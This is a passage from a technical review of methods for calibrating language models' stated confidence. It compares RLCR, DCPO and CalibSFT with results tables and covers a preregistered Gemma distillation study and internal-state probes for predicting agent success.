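But the proof leaves out how rising accuracy affects calibration. Suppose a model's right responses average 95% confidence and its wrong ones 85%. If right responses become 10 points more common, accuracy rises by 10 points and average confidence by only 1 point. Overconfidence falls by 9 points, so in this case improving accuracy also improves calibration. A model that states its confidence can also lower that number without changing its answer.

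A more convincing reason for concern is that RLCR gives each response one score for both its answer and its confidence. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem and gets one right. It states 50% confidence in one of the wrong attempts and 5% in each of the other seven, including the correct one. The table shows GRPO's scores, in standard deviations from the group's average.

| Attempt | Score with correctness reward | Score with RLCR reward |
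|---|---|---|
| Right, 5% confidence | +2.65 | +1.28 |
| Wrong, 5% confidence (six attempts) | −0.38 | +0.20 |
| Wrong, 50% confidence | −0.38 | −2.47 |

Under RLCR, six wrong attempts get a positive score because they stated a sensible confidence, 5%. Training therefore makes both their faulty reasoning and that stated confidence more likely.

Ma and colleagues' method, *Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization* (DCPO), prevents this by scoring the two parts separately. It scores the reasoning and answer for correctness, and the tokens that state the confidence for how accurate that confidence is. The target confidence is a mixture of the model's success rate on that question and the result of that attempt.

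| Qwen3-8B, average of five maths tests | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO's advantage over RLCR is mostly in accuracy. On average, RLCR is less than a point less accurate than GRPO, but the gap grows to 3.9 points if we use GRPO's 60.4% accuracy from tests that took confidence from its output probabilities. DCPO also did better than RLCR on programming tasks. On one set, RLCR solved 26.7% of the problems, DCPO solved 31.4% and GRPO solved 32.0%.

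*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* later also trained Qwen3-8B and found no such drop in accuracy. Average accuracy on eight maths tests was 64.2% with RLVR, 65.3% with RLCR and 64.7% with DCPO. On eight sets of general questions, the three methods were within 0.2 points of each other. RLCR can therefore lower accuracy, but it doesn't in every training run.

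Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule, because it uses the absolute distance from the target. If a model solves a question 70% of the time and the target gives equal weight to that success rate and the result of the attempt, the target is 85% after a right answer and 35% after a wrong one. A model that can't tell which attempts are right gets the smallest average distance by always stating 85%, which makes it 15 points overconfident. DCPO's low ECE suggests this did little harm on the maths tests.

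Other researchers train for the two goals at different times. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that diagnoses abdominal diseases. Some training rounds use example answers to teach it the diagnosis, and others use a log reward to train its stated confidence. The log reward alone would favour diagnoses that are sure to be wrong, but the example answers push the agent back toward correct ones.

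### Confidence that hardly varies

A model can't learn to state 30% confidence if it never outputs that figure while learning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* found that three open models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses to maths problems. RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's calibration error but didn't fix this shortage of low-confidence answers. The trained model was 39.1 points less accurate on one maths test than on another, but its stated confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

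Reinforcement learning adjusts a statement in proportion to how often the model makes it. Let π be the probability that the model states a particular confidence, u the average reward for stating it, and J the model's average reward overall. The push on that statement's score is

$$\pi(u - J)$$

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right and can state only 95% or 30%. Stating 95% gives an average squared error of 0.63, and stating 30% gives 0.21. If the model states each half the time, the push toward 30% is 0.106. If it states 30% only once in 100 attempts, the push is 0.004, about 25 times weaker.

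The proposed remedy, *CalibSFT*, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers have the model answer each training question 50 times and check the answers against a key. They then give each response a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model is right in 20 of 50 attempts, right responses get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%, so the average target across all 50 is 40%, the model's success rate.

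Most targets are 0% or 100%, because the model gets many of the questions wrong every time or right every time. The researchers therefore select equal numbers of responses for each target value. They train the model to state the target confidence for all these responses, but to imitate the reasoning only in the correct ones.

| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | CalibSFT, then RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, maths | 65.3% | 67.2% |
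| ECE, maths | 0.145 | 0.086 |
| AUROC, maths | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy, general questions | 44.0% | 45.7% |
| ECE, general questions | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| AUROC, general questions | 0.69 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT also improved average calibration and discrimination when the researchers combined it with DCPO and three other methods, without reducing average accuracy. On a small Gemma model, RLCR worked better with CalibSFT than alone. CalibSFT seems to work best as preparation for other methods. By itself, it cut ECE on general questions from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. Its main drawback is that it requires generating and checking 50 answers per question.

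### A filter that removed the doubt

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* shows how easily confidence training can fail. Jon-Paul Cacioli pre-registered the study, meaning he publicly filed his plan before seeing the results. He had Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. He then trained it to state 95% confidence on questions it had always got right, 5% on those it had always got wrong, and values in between for the rest.

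The plan included a filter that kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, so that the model wouldn't learn from wrong answers. This removed 893 questions. The model had never answered most of them correctly, so their confidence targets were 5%. Nearly all the remaining examples had high targets, so the model learned to state high confidence whatever the question.

| | Before training | With the filter | Without the filter |
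|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| AUROC | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
| Answers with near-maximum confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |

The planned experiment made the model slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the project should have stopped under the rules set in advance. Cacioli then removed the filter as an exploratory test, and AUROC, which measures this ability, rose to 0.774. Randomly shuffling the confidence targets removed the benefit, so the model had learned from the targets' values and not just from the format.

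The filter also failed to protect accuracy, which fell by about the same amount with or without it. CalibSFT is a better way to avoid teaching wrong answers because it keeps the failed responses but trains the model only on their confidence.

Even without the filter, the model's stated confidence was almost always either 95% or 5%. Its answers were right 77% of the time at 95% and 22% of the time at 5%. It was therefore about 18 points overconfident on one half of its answers and 17 points underconfident on the other. Its average overconfidence was close to zero because these errors cancelled out. The result comes from one model and one training run, and it needs replication.

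### Reading confidence from inside the model

A model's internal calculations can be a better guide to its mistakes than the confidence it states. A *probe* is a simple formula that uses numbers from those calculations to predict whether the model's answer is right. Cacioli fitted probes to the untrained Gemma model using 2,000 answers he had marked right or wrong. On new trivia questions, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.554 for the model's stated confidence.

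Mammen and colleagues built probes that estimate an agent's probability of success from the model's internal states. The agents wrote Python code, queried databases or ran commands in up to ten steps. The researchers recorded the model's internal state at the end of each action, averaged these states over the task, and compressed the average to 64 numbers. They then trained a logistic regression to predict success from these numbers, using past tasks that automatic checks had marked as successes or failures.

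The researchers tested three open models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters on all three kinds of task. This probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for a measure based on the average probability of the agent's tokens. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the probe also had a higher AUROC than a more elaborate method based on how token probabilities changed during the task. Its ECE was between 0.02 and 0.07. The researchers didn't compare the probe with the agents' stated confidence.

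A probe doesn't change the agent, so the agent's accuracy stays the same. Mammen and colleagues estimate that running a probe takes less than 0.05 milliseconds. The agent's own reports remain as overconfident as before, but the developer gets a better confidence score for deciding which work to check.

A probe may not work as well on new kinds of task. Mammen and colleagues tested their probes on new tasks, but always from the same benchmark they had fitted them on. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a simpler probe had an ECE of 0.10 on HotpotQA questions, which it was fitted to predict, but 0.38 on other sets, where its AUROC was only 0.53. A probe could also do well by recognizing easy tasks without detecting mistakes in the work. Probes also require access to the model's internal states, so people who use a commercial model through its ordinary interface would need the developer to supply the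 estimate.
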